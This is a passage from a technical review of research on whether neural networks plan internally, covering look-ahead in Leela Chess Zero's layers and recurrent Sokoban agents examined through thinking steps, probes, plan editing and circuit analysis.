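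Cruz admits that these results can't settle whether the network plans or recognises patterns in a sophisticated way. The dependence on position type could fit either. A general procedure for looking ahead shouldn't depend much on where the opponent captures. But the same head handles the same pattern of squares whether it occurs at the start of a sequence or two moves later, so the network hasn't just learned a separate rule for each move number.

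Leela's policy network is also an example of look-ahead in a system that can't use extra time. The network runs its 15 layers once and produces its move. It can't run for longer on a hard position, so it has no gain curve of its own. Testing for planning by allowing more time before a move would therefore miss this look-ahead, although information about future moves clearly affects the network's choice.

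### Strength layer by layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same network would choose after each layer of a single pass. They used the *logit lens*, a technique that skips the later layers and passes the activations directly to the part of the network that selects moves. They then had the resulting players compete in a tournament. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

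| Move read out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 2 | 730 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Output | 2,268 |

Strength rises by 642 points up to layer 5 and by only 89 over the next five layers. The largest gain comes in the last four layers, which add 1,186 points, half of them in the final layer. Gains from tree search, by contrast, shrink as the search grows.

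Each layer has its own weights and does a different part of the work, so adding a layer isn't like giving the same procedure more time, and these ratings don't form a gain curve in the sense used for search. The ratings also depend on how well the final move-selecting part can use each layer's output. That part was trained only on the last layer's output, so a middle layer may hold useful information in a form it can't use. This would help explain the plateau, since Jenner and colleagues found that information about the third move is most important in the middle layers.

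The moves ranked highest in each layer are not random, though. In one puzzle that needs a knight sacrifice, queen moves rank highest at the input, captures in the early layers, checks at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these choices lose, and the sacrifice ranks first only at the output. Across many positions, the move rankings in the middle layers barely correlate with the final ranking. The network reorders its candidates late in the pass instead of gradually becoming more confident in one.

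### Forgotten puzzles

The late reordering sometimes removes the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the output gets wrong *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. Almost half end in checkmate, and in about half of those the mate takes only two of the player's own moves.

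Look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles, although its result doesn't determine the move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and the middle layers find the right move by luck. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles.

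In the forgotten puzzles, the right move involves a sacrifice 87% of the time, and the network plays a quiet move instead 68% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that late layers favour safe play. They scored moves with standard chess measures such as king safety and threats, and found that early and middle layers give more weight to attacking moves, while late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Safe play is sensible in most ordinary positions, because giving away a piece usually loses.

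They then tested whether this preference causes the failures. They used positions from ordinary games to find a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it in layer 13. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, which is the fairer figure because nobody had filtered this set for look-ahead. But it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found. It makes play generally more aggressive, which suits puzzles because many need a sacrifice. The preference for safety probably causes many of the failures, but the recovery rate overstates how many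 solutions steering merely restored.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Leela's policy network learns to imitate a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93% of its visits to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They were probably too rare, and the network applied a preference that works in common positions but not in these.

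More computation can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, as can also happen when language models reason for longer. The final layer adds nearly 600 points of playing strength overall but makes the network worse on these puzzles. With enough external search, the full Leela engine solves them, but it needs more search when it starts from the final layer's probabilities than from the previous layer's. In positions where the final layer is already right, starting from its probabilities requires less search. Whether an extra stage of computation helps therefore depends on the position, which an average over many games doesn't show.

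### Representing a move and comparing several

The look-ahead in Leela could be part of inner trial, but it could also follow only one line. The network might recognise the whole pattern of sacrifice, capture and checkmate, represent all three moves, and recommend the first because the pattern usually wins. It could score the other legal moves with simple rules of thumb. Patching the square of the third move would then have the same large effect, and a probe would read that move just as well. Jenner and colleagues say that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Their puzzles have only one winning move, so they aren't suited to showing whether it does.

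Cruz came closer to showing that Leela compares the outcomes of different lines, using 609 positions in which the network gives two different first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it appears to represent continuations for at least two candidates and to use both. This doesn't establish that it compares their outcomes, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Anything that weakens one line raises the probability of the other, even if the network scores each line independently.

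In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network scores moves largely separately. They broke its activations into many small features, such as "squares that the opponent's rook defends", and identified the hundred that most affected each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature strongly affected later features for the same move (67% on average) but barely affected those for the other move (2%).

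Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The network could be working out each candidate move separately in order to choose between them at the end. But the separation also comes partly from the network's design, which calculates each move's score from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Two moves would therefore use mostly different features even if the network judged them by separate rules of thumb. The network compares the scores only at the last step, when it picks the highest, as every policy network does.

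One position from Lin and colleagues suggests that the network doesn't always choose moves by their predicted outcomes. White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A procedure that chose moves by predicting their results would find that the queen move wins immediately, with or without the pawn.

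The forgotten puzzles provide the same kind of evidence across many positions. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, produces a value for each position. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the position after the right move and on the position after the move the network chose. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the better value to the right move. A search one move deep would therefore have corrected nearly all of these choices, using only the network's own evaluations. In these positions, at least, the network represents the winning continuation and rates the resulting position higher when given it as input, but it doesn't choose the move that leads there.

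## Sokoban: a recurrent agent given extra steps before it moves

A recurrent network, unlike Leela's policy network, can run again on the same position before it acts. Guez and colleagues trained such an agent on Sokoban. Extra steps before it moved improved its results, which they took as a sign that it had learned to plan.

### The puzzle

In Sokoban, the player must get every box onto a target and can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against an outer wall can only move along the wall. Even placing a box on a target can be a mistake if it blocks the only route for another box. The agent earns a reward for placing that box and may not run into trouble until many moves later.

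Each level is an 8×8 grid inside an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets, and the agent gets 120 moves. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels, which they call unfiltered, and two harder sets. For the medium set, they kept only levels that a smaller trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts. They had reset this agent's memory at every step, so it had to start from scratch each time. The medium set therefore probably has an unusually high share of levels where longer computation helps.

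### Three layers, run three times

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps and how much it overwrites at each step. In the convolutional version, the memory is a grid laid out like the board, and each square's memory depends on its own previous contents and those of its eight neighbours. The network also feeds back a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can affect each other quickly.

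DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. If f is one run through the stack, x the current image of the board and s the memory, then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1},x_t),x_t),x_t)$$

The three runs use the same weights. A small final network then turns the result into move probabilities and a value. During a thinking step, x stays the same and the network applies f three more times. With six thinking steps, the agent runs the stack 21 times before its first move, instead of 3.

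The network has no component designed for search or for predicting the next position, and it wasn't given the rules. It learned from reward alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, none of which it had trained on. The next best design, a much larger network without memory, solved 96%.

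### Planning defined by behaviour

Most definitions of planning require an agent to consider possible future situations using a model of its environment, and by that standard it isn't clear that the DRC can plan. Guez and colleagues object that such definitions describe the mechanism of planning (look-ahead) rather than its effect (foresight). A network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly would show the same foresight in its moves, they argue, so it seems odd to deny that it is effectively planning. They therefore measure planning by an agent's behavior, and name three signs of it.

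One sign of planning is generalisation, because a planner can work out each new layout as it comes up, while a network that only maps positions to answers should struggle with the enormous number of possible layouts. When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with four boxes and tested it with seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. The rate fell by 18.5% for a smaller version, DRC(1,1), and by 34% for an earlier agent that used a model of the game.

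Another sign of planning is data efficiency, since the rules of a game are usually easier to learn than the right answer for every position. When trained on just 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse.

Something simpler than planning could explain both results. A convolutional layer applies the same rule to every square, so what it learns about a box in one part of the board also applies elsewhere. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory is a plain list of numbers instead of a grid, solved only 74% of the test levels, which shows that the grid layout is important.

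The last characteristic is the ability to use extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues expected this to be especially valuable where wrong decisions have irreversible consequences, as in Sokoban.

### Up to ten idle steps

To test this, Guez and colleagues gave trained networks extra steps to compute by replacing their first few actions with idle ones. Five networks each attempted the same 5,000 medium levels with up to ten idle steps at the start. With these steps, the DRC networks solved about 5% more levels, while a plain LSTM showed no such gain.

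The LSTM's result shows that idle steps don't help every recurrent network. It doesn't show which feature of the DRC makes those steps useful, because the LSTM has a different memory layout and also plays much worse.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent and found nearly the same gain. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The drop may have occurred because the agent had no idle action in training, so a long run of identical images may push its memory into states that training never corrected.

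The same replication reports how the agent's success without added steps grew during training, so the two can be compared.

| Training steps | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 76.6% |

The last doubling of training added 6.2 percentage points. If the 4.7% gain from six thinking steps is also in percentage points, it is about three quarters of the gain from that doubling. The amount of search compute needed to replace training compute depends on how the search compute is counted. A typical unfiltered level takes about 30 moves, so six extra steps add about a fifth to the compute for the whole level. By this count, roughly a third of an order of magnitude of search compute replaces one order of magnitude of training compute. If only the compute before the first move is counted, the six steps multiply it by seven,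 and it takes nearly four orders of magnitude of search compute to replace one of training compute.

Jones's figure of 1.2 for Hex lies between these two figures, but neither of them is reliable enough to compare with it. The training procedure makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of the run, which probably accounts for part of the gain from the last billion steps of training. Also, larger searches in Hex could replace more and more training, whereas in Sokoban extra steps before a move stop helping after the first few.

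Taufeeque and colleagues compared eight thinking steps with none and found that most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit grew a little until 200 million training steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect that the network gets better at detecting when a medium level needs more time, and so depends less on thinking steps the experimenter adds.

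### Which levels benefit

The levels that the agent solves only with more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed with the number of positions expanded by A*, a standard search algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The number of positions A* expands indicates how much search a level requires from a conventional program. They found no correlation between the two numbers, apart from a weak one at the upper end.

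A long solution may require little search, because a level can involve a lot of walking but few real choices. The time the agent needs seems to depend more on the length of the solution than on the number of alternatives. This would fit a process that extends one route bit by bit better than one that works through many routes. But the number of positions A* expands also depends on how it estimates the remaining moves, which here is the distance from each box to its nearest target. Different levels would be hard for a network that searched with better estimates, so the missing correlation is only weak evidence against search.

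Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and built long but straightforward levels in which the agent has to take boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. The agent solved these levels up to a size of 15×15 and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it got. On other large levels, extra time could help or hurt. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, and solved another with up to 16 but not with 32 or more.

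### Pushing a box too early

Taufeeque and colleagues think extra steps help largely by keeping the agent from committing too soon. They looked at the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without them. The agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than on an average level, unless it had the six thinking steps.

In one such level, the agent without extra time first pushes box C one square to the right. When it then tries to bring box A to its target, A blocks the way for box B, and the level becomes unsolvable. With six thinking steps, the agent brings A to its target first, which leaves room for B and then C.

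The DRC has to produce an action at every step, even if it has not computed for long enough to find a good one, whereas a chess program finishes its search before it moves. Idle steps let the DRC compute for longer before it moves, and the resulting gain shows that it needs several steps to find a good action.

The extra steps may do more than prevent a disastrous first push. Even without them, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, so it has usually had some time to compute before then. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the added time also lets the network form a more complete solution. The plan they read from the network's memory becomes longer and more accurate during the extra steps, which supports this conclusion.

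Extra time doesn't always improve the agent's route. In one level, it spares the agent a lot of walking back and forth before the first push. But in another, the agent without extra time moves box C out of the way, places A and B, and then places C and D on its way back. With six thinking steps, it starts with B and has to go back for A, so it solves the level more slowly.

### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes takes extra time on its own by walking in a circle back to where it started, without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

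In this replication the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it loses 0.6 points in a six-step pacing cycle. Training also discounts future rewards by 3% per step, so a six-step delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about a sixth. If pacing brought no benefit, two billion steps of training should have removed most of it.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent paces in cycles to gain computing time. When they forced it to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had without the change for at least 30 steps. So the walking itself made little difference in these levels, as long as the network got the same number of steps.

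They then trained new versions of the agent with an idle action. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for idling was set between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the idling penalty, the more the agent idled, but the total number of steps it spent idling or pacing stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that most pacing serves to gain time, because we wouldn't expect an agent that walked in circles by accident to do so less when the idling penalty fell. However, the new versions' success rates varied from 60% to 70%.

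Some cycles are probably accidents, since a quarter of the early ones still occurred when the agent was given six thinking steps. The agent also circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, and those cycles can't help it find a solution.

Pacing also affects the baseline in the idle-step experiments, because an agent with no forced steps may already walk in a circle for several moves while its network computes. The 4.7% is therefore the benefit of adding six steps to any time the agent already spends pacing, and the full benefit of time before the first push is probably larger.

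### Thinker: an agent that practises in a model

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, built a Sokoban agent whose extra steps, unlike the DRC's, can be observed. The agent has a learned model of the game that predicts the next image and the reward for any move. Before each real move, it makes 19 imaginary moves of its own choosing in this model. It can return to the real position at any point to try something else, and it must return after five moves in a row.

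After each imaginary move, the agent receives a summary of its attempts so far, including the average and best results for each possible first move. It has to learn how to use this information, and it could learn to ignore the model altogether. In one position, the trained agent tried four sequences, pushing different boxes towards targets, and then followed the third for its next five real moves, probably because that sequence had a high predicted return. It also learned to start again when an imaginary push had made the level unsolvable. An observer can follow these inner trials by watching the predicted images.

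Chung and colleagues trained this agent with 20 steps per move (19 imaginary and one real) and then tested it with other numbers of steps. Even at the end of training, planning in the model gave the agent a significantly higher success rate than a policy that had learned from the agent's moves but didn't use the model. In a separate experiment, they used the same number of steps in training and testing, and 10 steps per move were enough for the best performance. They cite an earlier result in which a conventional tree search needed 2,000 simulations to play Sokoban well.

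After 50 million frames of training, Thinker solved 95% of levels, and the DRC solved 93% without a model. Thinker learned faster at first, solving 88% after 20 million frames compared with the DRC's 80%, but it needed more computation per frame. A full training run took seven days for Thinker and two for the DRC on the same hardware. Both agents do better in Sokoban when given more steps before they move, but only Thinker's design shows what happens during those steps.

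The version of Thinker trained with no imaginary moves did worse than an ordinary agent trained without Thinker's additions. Chung and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the value estimates in its input, because hiding these a random 20% of the time restored normal performance. Comparing an agent with a version of itself that can't plan may therefore exaggerate the benefit of planning, if the restricted version is worse for some other reason.

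### MuZero: a search that often adds little

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, runs a tree search before each move but has to learn the model it searches with. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests MuZero with the search removed from different parts of the program on eight tasks: Sokoban, 9×9 Go, three Pac-Man-style or platform games, and three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body or mechanism.

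MuZero can use search to produce targets for training its policy, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final test. The table gives each version's median score across tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full program scores 100%. Versions that did not use the full search to produce targets looked only one step ahead.

| Search for targets | Search for training moves | Search in the test | Median score |
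|---|---|---|---|
| one step | no | no | 46.7% |
| full | no | no | 68.5% |
| one step | yes | no | 66.7% |
| full | yes | no | 90.3% |
| full | yes | yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. The policy had learned much of what the search found, as in Hex, and could play almost as well without it. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time.

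Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents much larger searches, of up to 625 simulations per move, on every task except Go. Results improved slightly in Sokoban and Acrobot, got worse in a small Pac-Man game and showed no overall change elsewhere. Across these tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal search. Errors in the learned model may add up over long sequences of predictions, but larger searches raised the median score by only about two points even when they used the real simulator instead.

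With its trained policy and 25 simulations per move, MuZero already solved 97% of Sokoban levels, so larger searches had few failures left to correct. The small improvement therefore doesn't show that its search was useless. On the tasks where larger searches changed nothing, a test based on extra computing time would have missed the tree search that MuZero ran before every move.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a less selective one that tried every available action from the current position and picked the one with the highest value. In Sokoban, this performed far worse than following the policy without search. They think the value estimates were unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes, because training had seldom covered the positions that follow. Comparing positions one move ahead introduced new mistakes in Sokoban, although the same kind of comparison would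 have corrected nearly every mistake in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

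## Sokoban: what the agent computes during the extra steps

Guez et al. judged the DRC only by its behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that idle steps help it in some way other than planning. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained their own copy of the agent and searched its memory for future moves. A later analysis of the network's weights partly showed how it puts those moves together.

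### Reading a plan square by square

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about a square from the numbers stored there. One probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next box will go. The other predicts whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did, so the probes predict the agent's behaviour, whether or not it is sensible.

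A large enough probe might solve the level by itself, and we would learn little about the network from its success. These probes have only 160 adjustable numbers (32 for each of the five answers) and read a single square. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the image of the board, and it did far worse. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares helped the control a lot but barely helped the probes on the network's memory. The network apparently stores what will happen on each square at that square's position in its memory.

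When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets, and often show a complete solution early in the level. Some arrows are missing or wrong. The boxes' routes contain far fewer mistakes than the agent's walking route, so Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then adds the agent's route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each because the plan is still forming. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the moves and makes few false predictions. The probe for boxes scored 86.4% and the probe for the agent's steps 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, the look-ahead Cruz found in Leela fades after about seven moves.

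### The plan during fifteen extra rounds

The network runs three rounds of computation per step, so five idle steps give it 15 extra rounds. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels and applied their probes after every round. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better as the rounds went on. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement, and also found that the plans' unbroken chains of predicted pushes, starting from the boxes, grew longer.

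A rising score means that the decoded plan is getting closer to what the agent will eventually do, which could happen even if the plan weren't improving. But the agent solves more levels after idle steps, so its plans probably do improve.

The same probe supports the idea that the agent paces in circles to gain time. On hard levels, the F1 score was 51% at the start of a pacing cycle and 68% at matching moments in other levels, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. During a cycle, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles, and the plan grew by 2.0 squares per step instead of 1.4. Some of this difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve.

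### Editing the plan

As with Leela, a probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers have to change the stored plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent can walk to the boxes either way, and in the other half it can push a box to its target either way. Normally the agent takes the short route. For each answer k, the probe has learned a vector w, the pattern of activations that it treats as evidence for that answer. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the memory g of a chosen square:

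$$g' = g + w_k$$

At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, both for these edits and for edits that used random vectors of similar size.

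| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vector | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: probe vector | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Each random figure is an average over five probes, whose success rates vary so much that at least one random probe must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels for the agent's route in layers 2 and 3. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route is sometimes enough to deter the agent from taking it. The probe vectors still did much better, except for the box's route in layer 1, where the difference is modest. The difference is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

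Levels built with two neat routes are easier to steer than ordinary ones. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore edited single moves in the hard levels, with a more exact method. If h is the network's activations and p the probe's vector for a direction, then h·p is the probe's score for that direction, and the edit

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

is the smallest change that raises the score to at least a chosen level α. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

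Editing the box plan changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures seemed to involve pushes that would have trapped the box, such as against a wall it would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, which gave the best-case figure of 82.5%. But three independent tries, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87% of the time, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the agent was avoiding bad pushes.

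Editing the agent's planned steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% at best, whereas Bush and colleagues had succeeded more than 90% of the time with the same kind of edit. Their choice of levels probably explains much of the difference. In those levels, the agent could choose freely between two ways of walking to the boxes, while in an ordinary level the next push largely determines where it has to walk. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good walking routes, editing the agent's steps did make it commit to one of them.

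The edits also had to continue for their effect to last. On a nearly empty board, the agent followed an imposed detour for four steps, then switched to a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan from the board rather than storing a plan and carrying it out.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy solved with five idle steps than without them. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies benefited reliably from the idle steps only once the probes could read the plan.

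The timing supports the view that readable plans caused the gain from idle steps, because they did not appear long after the gain, and if they had, they could hardly have caused it. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edits, because a network learns many things in its first 50 million steps, and any of them might correlate with the gain.

### A route on a small board

Probes and edits show that the network has a plan and uses it, but finding out how it makes the plan requires looking at the weights. A circuit analysis published in 2025 and revised in 2026 examined the weights of a DRC with the same three-layer design.

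The network's three layers each hold 32 numbers per square, which can be seen as 96 maps of the board, called channels. Many of these are *path channels*, each tied to one direction. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The network updates the maps with *kernels*, small grids of weights used to calculate a square's new value from the values on and around it.

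In this example, a box starts on square A. Below A are squares B and C, and below C is the outer wall. To the right of C are D, E and the target, T. The only other way out of A is to the right, to one free square, X, with a wall beyond it. The solution is to push the box down twice and then right three times. The finished plan has high values on A and B in a "down" channel and on C, D and E in a "right" channel.

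The network starts this plan at both ends. Kernels that read the image detect the box and the target a few squares away and switch on short pieces of route beside each. Near A, one piece leads down and another leads right, and near T, a piece on E leads right, onto the target.

Other kernels then lengthen each piece one square at a time. The route from the box grows down from A to B, while the route from the target grows backwards from E to D and C. A separate kernel makes turns by passing activity from the "down" channel to the "right" channel, which joins the two pieces at C. Because this kernel is weaker, the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something stops it. These kernels act as a simple model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push.

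Meanwhile, the other piece has grown from A to X and reached the wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend routes also carry these values back along the route. The "right" channel's values fall at X and then at A, which removes the dead end.

At A, the "down" and "right" channels also lower each other's values, so the stronger one grows stronger and the weaker one fades. The dead end has weakened "right", so "down" ends up stronger. Channels for the agent's own steps then copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand above A to push the box down. A last group of channels selects the next move.

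In the real network, all of this happens at once across the board and for all four boxes. Kernels move information only one square per layer, so a long route takes several rounds, which would explain why extra rounds make the plans longer. The network also keeps separate channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and for later moves, because a box may cross the same square twice in different directions. Only the near-term channels compete with each other, so the network can store a later move without suppressing it.

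### Switching off parts of the circuit

The study that traced the circuit also tested whether the network depends on these channels. The test replaced the activations in one group of channels with values cached from a single step, which should remove anything the group had built up over time. Doing this to the 59 channels linked to planning reduced the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining 37 channels. The planning group's larger size could explain part of the difference, but replacing a random selection of 37 planning channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

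They also tested how the network prunes dead ends. In a 20×20 level where the plan runs into a wall and has to back up, they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive. The network never found the right route and kept a plan that went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for moments when a piece of plan lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but only 48.9% in the channels for near-term moves, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

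A level built to test competition between routes had two equally good routes for a box. Both started with similar strength, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. Removing the kernels that connect the two directions left both routes active.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, that competition emerged after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. This is within the 50 million steps in which Bush and colleagues, studying a different copy of the agent, saw plans and the gain from idle steps appear together.

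### Long corridors, and a network that can't wait

The circuit also helps explain why the agent failed zig-zag levels of 16×16 and above, no matter how many idle steps it got. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. On a large board they fade out after 10 to 15 squares, and more rounds can't extend the route from there. The failures might also have come from a change to the network. The part that picks the move accepts only the original board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced it with probes for the next move, which agree with the original choice about 78% of the time on medium levels.

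Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the same network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. On the level with the dead end, the limit rose from below 30×30 to 40×40. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed chaotically. The original network therefore has a working method for finding routes, but its signal is too weak for boards much larger than those it trained on. Its gain curve is flat on a 16×16 zig-zag level, so anyone relying on that curve would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't plan.

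Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a larger network without memory, which starts from scratch at every step. Its box probe scored 84.5%, nearly as high as the DRC's, and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The network forms its plan layer by layer within a single pass and doesn't improve it over later steps. Like Leela's policy network, it represents future moves but can't use idle steps. Although its plan is nearly as readable as the DRC's, it solves fewer levels, at 59.4% of the medium set compared with 76.6%.

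### Candidates, evaluation and choice

The first part of inner trial is generating candidates, and the evidence that the DRC does this has become stronger over time. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend several routes at once, but routes for different boxes are parts of one plan, not alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the planned route for a box change during a level, but found no sign that the network held two plans at the same time. The level with two equally good routes does show such a sign, because both routes were active for the same box before one suppressed the other. It is still unknown whether the network ever compares two complete solutions, with the boxes in a different order, rather than two routes for a single box.

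The most disputed question is whether the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues say that planning requires evaluating plans by predicting their consequences, and they believe the DRC does this. Their evidence consists of examples. In one, the decoded plan first sends a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The agent would then be standing in the corridor's entrance, unable to get around the box to push it further. Over the next few rounds, the plan changes to a longer route that works.

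In this example, no wall blocks the box itself. Negative values from walls in the box's path would not obviously remove such a route, so the network may also account for where the agent can stand. But Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand, chose the examples to illustrate evaluation, and present them as qualitative evidence. They don't report how often the network detects such a problem.

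Bush and colleagues show the network reassigning boxes when two routes conflict. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target, which any reliable evaluation of the whole plan would rule out.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked directly for evaluations of separate plans. The network outputs an estimate of the total reward it will get, and they trained probes to predict this estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of its variation, while probes that read single squares explained between 41% and 79%. When the researchers inspected the single-square probes' output, they saw no pattern of different values for different plans. They think the whole-board probes were probably counting the squares that the agent will step on, since every step reduces the reward.

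For this reason, and because the number of idle steps a level needs doesn't match the effort of a conventional search, they conclude that the DRC doesn't search by generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest value. They have low confidence in this conclusion, and add that the rest of their evidence fits either a search or a process that gradually refines one plan.

The circuit analysis suggests that they may have looked for the evaluation in the wrong place. It concludes that the strength of a route in the path channels serves as its value. Strength falls when a route hits an obstacle, spreads along the route in both directions, and determines which route survives. The network needs no separate score, so a probe trained on its reward estimate could easily have missed the evaluation.

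This strength measures something much cruder than expected reward, though. In one test, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although the extra pushes lost at least 0.6 points. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually chooses short routes because they tend to be finished first, not because it compares their lengths.

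The evidence is strongest for the last part of inner trial, that its result decides what the agent does. Editing the box plan changes how the agent pushes the boxes. Removing the negative values at a wall leaves the network with an impossible plan, and removing the competition between plans leaves it with two at once. If route strength counts as an evaluation, the evaluation affects the agent's choice.

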